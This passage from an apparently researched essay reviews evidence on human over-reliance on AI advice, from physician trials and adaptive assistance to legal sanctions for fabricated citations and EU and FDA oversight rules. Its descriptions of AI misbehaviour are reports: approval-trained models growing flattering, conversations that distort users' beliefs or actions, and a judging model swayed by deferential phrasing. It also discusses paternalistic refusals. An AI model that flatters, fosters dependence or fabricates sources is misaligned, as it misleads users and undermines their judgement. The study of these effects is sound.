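A warning is more useful if it appears only where the advice is likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues showed in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that wrong ChatGPT advice could mislead physicians who had taken a course in using it. They then tested a remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in the advice for three of the cases.

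One group of physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, which was meant to set expectations, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for the advice on each case, which were meant to direct attention. The other group saw only the advice. The first group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

In the registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the traffic light is based on how confident three models are in the advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself each give a confidence rating, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and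 produce a red light.

The gain could have come from closer scrutiny or from the information in the ratings. Physicians may have reread the case after seeing a red light and found the mistake. But they could also have improved their scores by rejecting any advice with a red light without examining it. Patients would still benefit, but the physicians would be relying on the light instead of ChatGPT. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the group without the light had neither the models' ratings nor a cue to look harder.

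Researchers could separate them by adding a group that gets only an instruction to check every case. They could also include some flawed advice with a green light. If physicians accepted this flawed advice more often than colleagues who saw no light, they would be following the light instead of checking the advice.

The headline result combines all six cases, so it does not show how scores changed on the three without errors. If those scores did not change, scores on the flawed cases rose by about 15 points. If extra caution lowered physicians' scores on the error-free cases by 5 points, scores on the flawed ones rose by about 20. Errors are usually rarer at work than in the trial, so the effect on error-free cases matters more there. If 10% of the advice were flawed, the light would raise the average score by about 1.5 points in the first scenario but lower it by about 2.5 points in the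 second. Green lights could also have raised scores on the error-free cases by reassuring physicians who would otherwise have rejected good advice.

The traffic light may work less well on errors that models make on their own. The researchers put the mistakes into the advice deliberately, so GPT-5.1 was rating claims it might never have made. It may be more confident in its own mistakes, and the other two models may make the same ones.

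Even a fairly accurate warning can make people careless about everything it doesn't flag. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI-drafted letters contain an error, and a doctor catches 20 of them unaided. A warning is then added that flags 40 of the errors and also 95 correct letters. If she now catches 70% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the others, she will catch 29 in total. If the warning flags only 25 of the errors and she catches the same percentages, she will catch 20, the same as before, and will also have to deal with the false alarms.

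### Annoyance and habitual clicking

Designs that slow people down can be unpopular. Participants in the meal experiment rated the versions with cognitive forcing as more complex than ordinary advice. On the questions the AI got wrong, people did worse if they trusted it more and would have liked to use it often. A company that chooses the design its users like best could therefore choose the one that lets through the most errors. But if the design is too irritating, staff may stop using the tool or switch to another one.

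Cognitive forcing also helps some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. On the questions the AI got wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed such thinking more. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

An extra step can become automatic too. Users of Claude Code approve more than 90% of its permission requests. A doctor who must enter her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's might learn to type "viral infection" every time, which would leave a record of an independent judgement she never made. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias. This may be because people who have answered a question about the advice feel that they have checked it.

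The experiments are too short to show how quickly such habits form. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes in the studies by Buçinca and by Kim and colleagues, and an hour in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Microsoft warns product teams that many measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells them to test each one with users. A test lasting several months would also show whether people still stop to think after seeing a thousand prompts.

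Requiring the extra step only in doubtful or dangerous cases would reduce annoyance and routine clicks. For example, a hospital could ask staff to work out a dose independently only when the drug is dangerous in excess. This rule would not depend on the AI detecting its own mistakes.

### Counting the effects on right and wrong advice

A design that helps people reject wrong advice can still make their decisions worse overall. The effect depends on how often the AI is right:

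Change in accuracy = share of advice that is right × change on those cases + share that is wrong × change on those cases

In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing raised people's accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by roughly 5 points when the AI was right. Because the AI was wrong 25% of the time, the net gain was about 1 point. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, their accuracy would fall by nearly 4 points. Cognitive forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. These figures are rough, and people might trust a better AI more, but they show why a design that helps people use an unreliable AI can make them less accurate with a more reliable one.

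The best design in the experiment by Kim and colleagues also depends on the AI's accuracy. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants were most accurate when shown sources alone, at about 53%, compared with 48% for explanations alone. If 90% of the answers had been right and participants had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been 74% with both sources and explanations, 72% with explanations alone, and 69% with sources alone.

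An organisation may reasonably accept lower accuracy to avoid the worst mistakes. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the cognitive forcing in the meal experiment would prevent as much harm as it caused if each mistake from following bad advice were about five times as harmful as each mistake from ignoring good advice. That might be true of a drug dose, where following bad advice can kill a patient and ignoring good advice may only delay treatment, but it is unlikely to be true of the wording of a routine letter.

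## Adapting the assistant from usage data and feedback

A delay that makes a hasty doctor reconsider may only slow down a careful one, so an organisation can adapt the assistance instead of using one design for everyone. It repeatedly estimates how a user responds to good and bad advice and uses the result to adjust the assistance. The estimate might come from planted errors, expert review or signals such as very fast acceptance of advice. The change might apply to one person, to everyone (as when Penda Health adjusted its alert thresholds) or to the model itself.

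The second measurement can show an improvement even if the change to the assistant had no effect. Suppose everyone in a firm accepts 30% of wrong answers, and the firm tests each person with ten planted errors. By chance, about 15% of the staff will accept five or more, and this group will accept 54% on average. If the firm gives only these people extra warnings and tests them again, their average will fall to about 30% even if the warnings do nothing. To find out whether the warnings work, the firm has to give them to only some of this group and compare those people with the rest of the group.

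### Adjusting the help to each user

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested such a loop online in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many fictional aliens as they could by solving logic puzzles. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the first experiment, with 147 people, the researchers also planted a wrong recommendation in every fourth puzzle during the first ten minutes.

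They divided the participants into a more reliant half and a less reliant half. People's responses to just two planted errors placed them in the correct half 92% of the time. Adding response times, general reliance on the AI or personality scores did not improve the prediction. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), an earlier study with a very similar task, also found that personality was a poor predictor, although each person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable through the session.

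Two tests per person seem far too few, since airport screeners needed more than a hundred for a reasonably reliable score, but sorting people into two halves is easier than measuring each person's rate. The researchers also defined the halves by how people behaved in the first ten minutes, which apparently included their responses to the planted errors, so some of the 92% may result from that definition.

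In the second experiment, 526 people saw two planted errors, which took about six minutes, and then received one of four kinds of help. In the adapted version, more reliant users saw the AI's advice before answering if the AI was certain, and got no advice if it was uncertain. Less reliant users always got advice, usually before answering. Choosing the best medicine earned full credit, and choosing the second-best earned half. The table shows how many percentage points people scored above or below the AI.

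| Help after the two planted errors | More reliant users | Less reliant users |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the user's own group | +3 | +5 |
| Adapted to the other group | −3 | +8 |
| Advice always shown first | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 |

The adapted help made more reliant users more accurate, but it made no significant difference across all participants. Sorting users may also have been unnecessary, because giving everyone the version designed for more reliant users would have worked at least as well. In the table, less reliant users who received that version scored 8 points above the AI and took about 40 seconds per puzzle, compared with 51 seconds for those who received the version designed for them.

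That version had an advantage that real software lacks, because the researchers treated the simulated AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. Withholding uncertain advice therefore removed every wrong recommendation and left only the best and second-best ones. A real model may recommend a wrong dose with high confidence, and the doctor most likely to accept that dose would still see it.

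The adapted help also seems to have changed the habits it was based on. Less reliant users accepted 41% of wrong recommendations with adapted help, compared with 18% with a random mix. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people who saw a mix of help for longer learned to verify the AI's answers, and that switching early to adapted help kept others from forming this habit. A hospital that classified a doctor as careful and never retested her would miss such a change.

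Software can also learn from data which kind of help to give. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first had 142 people choose exercises for fictional characters. On each question, the software picked one of four options almost at random: no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or advice on request. The researchers then used these records to estimate the value of each kind of help in each situation. A situation included the AI's uncertainty, the person's knowledge and how much the person enjoyed effortful thinking. The estimates came from repeated use of this formula:

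New value = old value + learning rate × (reward + γ × best value at the next question − old value)

To improve accuracy, the researchers rewarded correct answers and set γ to 0, so only the current question counted. To improve learning, they rewarded correct answers on a later test without AI and set γ to 0.99, so early help could be credited for a result many questions later.

In a test with 316 people, those who enjoyed effortful thinking more got 75% of questions right with the accuracy version, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. In a second test, with 964 people, the accuracy version did better than fixed advice with explanations, explanations alone and randomly chosen help. Its main rule was to give no help where the AI was wrong and a recommendation with an explanation where the AI was right. Like the alien experiment, these results therefore show what adaptation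 can achieve when the software can identify the AI's errors fairly reliably.

The learning version had weaker results. In the first test but not the second, people who were less fond of effortful thinking learned more with it than with the accuracy version. Such people also seldom asked for advice when it was available only on request, so a button may leave them without help they need.

Over-reliance was a poor guide to learning. The learning version often gave an explanation without a recommendation to people who were less fond of effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that this kind of help caused more over-reliance than the other kinds, even though this group learned more from the version that used it most. An organisation that adjusted its assistant only to reduce over-reliance might remove the help that teaches its staff most.

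Newer work adapts the assistant to the user's current trust in it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose written cases. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned after each one who had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

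In the adapted version, the AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Depending on the task, the supporting reasons reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, and the counterarguments reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. Showing supporting reasons in every case was less useful and made the doctors less accurate. Among laypeople, a ten-second pause when trust was high also helped, but it didn't help to show a message saying the AI was thinking when trust was low and no extra reasoning was taking place.

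These results come from only 20 doctors per group. They also compare only moments of low or high trust. The explanations may have changed whose trust stayed low or high, so the groups may no longer have been comparable later in the session. The method would also be hard to use at work because it requires people to rate their trust after every case, and a doctor with 40 letters to sign is unlikely to fill in 40 ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but they could not predict moments of low or high trust accurately enough.

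### Showing professionals their own record

A simpler change is to tell people how they have been using the advice. A doctor who believes she catches nearly every error may check more carefully after learning that she accepted six of the last 20 errors. However, trials that isolate the effect of this feedback on professionals are hard to find. Penda told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved, but also coached them at the same time. Maier and colleagues tested feedback separately, but on people practising fractions. Srinivasan and Thomason told all their participants who had been right, so they had no comparison group without feedback.

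A hospital could run such a trial by sending a monthly report to a random half of its doctors and planting errors in both groups' drafts. Each report should cover the correct advice the doctor rejected as well as the wrong advice she accepted, and show how uncertain the figures are.

### Signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations

Developers can also change how the model responds. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) considers both these changes and changes to the interface. To change the model's responses, a developer needs to know which conversations involve dependence and what the model did in them.

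In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such conversations among about 1.5 million held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, no researcher read them. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. Another rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe", and software grouped similar cases and summarised them.

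Anthropic reports severe signs of reliance and dependency in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, or about 600 in the sample. "Severe" meant the user seemed unable to function without the AI. Moderate signs, such as distress when the AI was unavailable, appeared in roughly 1 in 500.

These figures count conversations, so they do not give the share of users who are dependent. Someone who consults Claude all day contributes many conversations, and someone who never mentions their dependence may not be counted. Missing such users is an especially serious problem for professional work. A developer who can no longer find a bug alone may ask for fixes every day without writing anything that suggests distress, and the first model would probably filter out those requests as technical.

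The ratings are also approximate. They were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for every conversation except those humans rated "severe".

Most of the study measured the potential for harm, because a conversation seldom shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a doctor, who could harm a patient by controlling access to treatment and shaping what the patient believes about the illness. Whether the patient is harmed depends on how the doctor uses that power. The researchers looked at whether a conversation with an AI could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and they counted the harm as actual only if the user's own messages suggested that it had happened.

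| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column can exceed the number of severe cases because it includes conversations with moderate potential. In typical cases of distorted action, users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

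Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual distortion are probably lower bounds, since many people who regret following advice never tell the AI. But false alarms could inflate the figures. A rate of 1 in 5,600 is about 270 conversations in the sample, and a method that wrongly flagged only 1 conversation in 10,000 would produce 150 false alarms.

### Why approval ratings can reward dependence

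Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings of potential harm to a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations in which users had given a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have already acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. It was above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they still believed them.

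The researchers did not show that the harmful features caused the approval. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The result also concerns distorted beliefs, values and actions, while the study rated reliance on a separate scale. Conversations with stronger signs of reliance were, however, more likely to have the potential for distortion.

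Even so, the result points to a problem with training on approval. Developers commonly train a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people will prefer, and then train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. A standard formula connects the scores to people's choices:

Probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

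Suppose a junior developer asks why her program crashes. Reply A gives her corrected code, and reply B explains how to find the fault and lets her try. If 80% of people in her position prefer A, the formula gives A a score 1.39 higher than B's, and training makes replies like A more common. She may be right to prefer A when she has a deadline. But if B would have taught her to fix the next ten crashes herself, the score doesn't include that benefit, because she gave her rating before any of them happened. If she becomes less able to work alone, she will have more reason to prefer A next time.

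In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of release because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 invented conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw out a harmful reply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of them 32 times. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not substantially change the rate of harmful replies, whereas the rate should have fallen if the model penalised them. The preference model was therefore better than one would expect from the raw approval ratings, but it did not reliably steer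 Claude away from harmful replies.

Another Claude model judged which replies were harmful, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same advice depending on whether the reply included a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who trained an assistant on these verdicts might teach it to add the phrase without changing the advice.

Feedback data can also mislead a developer who wants to know whether a new model has fixed the problem. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' habits had changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people may also complain about them less, so conversations about personal problems would make up more of the feedback even if they were no more common.

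### What developers have changed

OpenAI has used production data to reduce emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which it defines as attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI wrote descriptions of good and bad replies with the help of mental health experts, trained a new version of GPT-5 and measured again.

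OpenAI reported that the new model gave about 80% fewer undesirable replies in real conversations of this kind. It also reported that experts who compared answers to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, and that 97% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standard in an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. The company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

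This follows the correction loop more closely than most published work, but all three results describe the model's replies, so they do not show that users became less attached. A user might ignore a suggestion to call a friend, or move to another chatbot. To measure reliance, OpenAI could give the new model to a random group of consenting users and compare their later use and wellbeing with those of users who kept the old one. Encouraging lonely users to see friends may also do nothing to reduce professional over-reliance, such as that of a lawyer who no longer reads contracts.

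Developers can also reduce their dependence on approval ratings by writing down how the model should behave and generating training examples from that document. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting a lesson in how to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of help.

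OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has had a section on users' real-world ties since October 2025. The section discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, with examples about loneliness and relationship advice. Anthropic's test is more useful for professional skills, but it is hard to apply in a single conversation, where the junior developer may ask for a quick fix without mentioning that she is trying to learn.

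HumanAgencyBench, which Sharma and colleagues cite, uses simulated requests to test whether an assistant supports people's control over their own decisions. Its six parts include encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. The assistants tested showed low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers. Like OpenAI's tests, the benchmark scores the replies and does not measure what people can do afterwards.

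Anthropic also notes that its safeguards mostly examine individual exchanges, so they may miss patterns that build up over time. It suggests studying individual users across conversations. That would make it easier to notice when someone has stopped attempting a task alone, but the company would have to link conversations that people may have expected to stay separate.

### Whether withholding help is paternalistic

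A solicitor who asks for a contract summary may reasonably object if the assistant tells him to read the contract first. He is responsible for the work, and he knows his deadlines and his client better than the assistant does. He may also have decided that he can do without the skill of summarising contracts.

Sharma and colleagues' framework partly supports him. They do not consider deference harmful in itself, and they count a loss of skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, form their own judgements or act on their values. They also warn that an AI system that substitutes its values for the user's can disempower the user, even if this is meant to help. An assistant that refuses to write code because its developer thinks people ought to learn programming does something similar. The researchers acknowledge that the high approval ratings may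 partly reflect a lasting wish to hand over some decisions.

One reply is that people can choose restrictions for themselves. A trainee could turn on a mode that gives hints before answers, and turn it off when a deadline is close. Her decision to use the mode may be a better guide to what she wants than a thumbs down she gives to a hint while working late. But this doesn't help people who never turn the mode on, and they may need it most.

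Another reply is that professional work affects other people. A hospital can require a doctor to enter the dose she would prescribe before she sees the AI's recommendation, even if she would rather not, because the patient bears the risk. But for the same reason, if the AI detects that a dose is dangerous, the hospital should not withhold the warning to let her practise.

The objection is weaker when the software withholds advice that is probably wrong. The software in the alien experiment did this for the more reliant users, who lost little of value as a result. Even then, the software should tell users that it has withheld an answer and let them ask for it. Otherwise, a doctor who sees no warning may assume that the AI found nothing wrong.

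## Duties to check AI output in law and regulation

Professionals who sign AI-written work usually have a duty to check it. Court filings are useful for studying whether that duty corrects over-reliance, because a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists, and judges often publish what they find when a lawyer didn't check.

### Fabricated citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, mostly invented case citations. By late November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. Their brief cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). When the court questioned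 them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

The February 2026 decision in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how a lawyer came to file false material. The appeal concerned penalties against a lawyer for suing without investigating his client's claims. His colleague filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, which Chief Judge Elrod listed one by one. The colleague wrote that an earlier court had reversed a penalty it had actually upheld, and attributed invented statements to the opposing side.

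The lawyer first told the court she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the false quotations. She then said she had used AI only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and that she had checked none of it. It fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

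Searching each opinion for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotations, so lack of skill doesn't explain this failure. She had also been reminded of her duties. About three months before she filed the brief, a judge in another case had found that she acted recklessly, and she had sworn that her firm was reinforcing diligence and candour.

Training doesn't guarantee that lawyers check AI output either. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who headed his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 of its staff. When opponents pointed out fabricated quotations in his brief, he admitted using AI to revise it without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

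### Why the counts are not a rate

An invented case enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a court discusses it in a decision and Charlotin finds that decision. Even counts of the detected cases differ. In early June 2026 his database had 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

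Nobody knows how many lawyers filed AI-written briefs without being challenged, or how many of those briefs contained errors. If one court has 50 recorded cases and another has 10, the first may have more careless lawyers, more filings or more watchful judges. Most of the people in the database aren't professionals. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

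Researchers could get a better estimate of hallucinated citations in legal filings by checking every citation in a random sample, whether or not anyone had complained about the filing. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, similarly audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers regardless of complaints, and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Researchers studying legal filings would also need a sample from before ChatGPT, because people make citation errors without AI too. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested an AI citation checker on briefs from 2012 to 2021, which found more than ten errors that the human authors had missed.

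### Fines and certification rules

Penalties vary widely. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. These figures include orders to pay the other side's legal fees, which can far exceed the fine. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the law firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over an AI-assisted submission full of errors (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

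Other judges have been lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to be careful, while a dissenting judge wanted to impose a sanction.

Some courts now require anyone who files a document to vouch for its citations. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. The orders that introduced the rule, the Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026), also stopped local courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI.

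The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit went further in November 2026, with a rule that requires filers to certify, from the start of 2027, that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. If a filer violates the rule, judges may disregard the affected argument, strike out the document or dismiss the appeal. The Fifth Circuit, which decided the *Fletcher* case, considered a certification rule in 2024 but rejected it because lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents.

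A lawyer can meet a duty to verify citations and still rely too much on AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of briefs in which every case is real but no lawyer seems to have thought through the argument. Judges can look up a citation much more easily than they can tell whether a lawyer exercised any judgement.

Software can help with verification, but it does not fully replace human checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and combined them with false case summaries written by language models. Their agent, using GPT-5, found 84% of the errors, but about 59% of the passages it flagged contained no error. It caught only 53% of wrong page references, partly because the page numbers are often available only in paid databases. People representing themselves seldom have access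 to these databases, so the same duty to verify is harder for them to meet.

### Whether penalties have reduced the errors

Publicity around *Mata v. Avianca* did not stop lawyers from filing fake citations. Vaquill AI counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. But lawyers' use of AI also grew, so the numbers might have risen faster without penalties.

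Charlotin's worldwide count has recently begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, though the last figure covers less than eight weeks. Courts also take time to act. In *Fletcher*, about five months passed between the brief and the fine, so some autumn decisions concern spring briefs. The count also depends on Charlotin continuing the work, which he told Bloomberg Government was "starting to feel a bit too much".

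If the fall is real, penalties may not be the main cause. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. But Liu and colleagues at Princeton had found no steady improvement across eight versions of ChatGPT asked to draft legal documents. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early versions to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Newer models may be better. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Elrod observed that AI now often attributes false quotations or statements of law to real cases, which opponents are more likely to miss than a case that doesn't exist.

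There is little sign that tougher enforcement caused the fall. Langham (2026) counted monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 American cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 cases in 2026 up to late July (9%), although courts may still impose them in some of the newer cases.

A typical fine also gives lawyers little financial reason to check. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing a fabricated citation, the court notices half of these, and 27% of the lawyers it catches pay $3,000. The expected fine is about $20, much less than an hour of a lawyer's time is worth. Public embarrassment, suspension and a lost case are worse than a fine and probably deter lawyers more.

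Researchers could use the Tenth Circuit's new rule to test whether certification works. They could sample filings from before and after January 2027 and compare them with filings in the Fifth Circuit, which has no such rule. They should check the filings themselves rather than count court decisions, because judges who are looking for violations will find more of them.

### The EU's oversight rules

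Court rules make the person who signs a filing responsible for checking any AI output in it. The European Union's AI Act divides the duty to check between the maker of a system and the organisation that uses it, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants and AI that helps judges research the law, but generally not a lawyer's drafting tool.

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on output automatically. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage to a database. With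 some exceptions, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In experiments, physicians trained to judge AI output critically still accepted planted errors, so a warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough to prevent over-reliance. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that people must be able to catch.

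Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the system appears to present a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the maker. The article doesn't mention workload, though "support" could reasonably include enough time to check the output.

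These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts.

### The FDA's position

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the makers of medical software, not the doctors who use it. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Meeting this condition does not ensure that clinicians will actually check the advice. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption.

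In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA warned that automation bias was more likely when software gave a single answer instead of several options, and when clinicians had little time. It therefore treated much software of this kind as a medical device. It relaxed that position in January 2026, and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible where there is one right treatment, although a doctor who sees no alternatives has less to prompt them to question the recommendation.

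The FDA has so far mainly made recommendations and asked for advice on monitoring. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged makers of AI-enabled devices to plan how they would monitor performance after release. In a request for public comment that September, it asked how to evaluate these devices in real use, including how clinicians interact with them. Neither document required hospitals to find out how often their doctors accept wrong advice from the devices.

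### The case against oversight duties

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument runs as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and override it.
2. Research shows that people often can't.
3. The policies therefore offer little protection, but they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms by promising that someone will catch the mistakes.
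4. When harm follows, the agency and the software company can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure the way the front of a car absorbs a collision.

The second step is much stronger for some tasks than for others. An official who sees a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending cannot look up the right answer. A lawyer can look up a case, so it is fair to blame her for citing one that doesn't exist. The argument is stronger against a hospital that makes a junior doctor responsible for errors she cannot recognise.

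Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the agency's proposal. Anthropic acted on similar evidence about human oversight when it moved routine approval of its coding agent's actions from users to software.

Defenders of oversight reply that people can oversee AI effectively under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own behaviour and the right intentions. In practice, an employer has to provide training, a manageable workload and the authority to refuse. For example, a doctor who takes 75 seconds to read an AI-drafted discharge letter needs 50 minutes to read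 40, without comparing any with the patient's record. If her hospital allows 20 minutes, she can't perform her duty to check them.

Much of Green's criticism still holds under this reply, since a duty alone provides none of these conditions. Employers would also have to show that the conditions improve checking. A hospital, for example, could plant errors in the letters and see whether its doctors catch more of them after getting more time.

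### Workload

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note that lawyers caught with fabricated citations have often told courts they had no time to check. This is weak evidence, because a lawyer facing a penalty has good reason to say so. But experiments support the general point that people check automated systems less well when they are busy. In a 1993 flight simulation study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people missed many more failures of an automated system when they had two other tasks than when monitoring was their only job.

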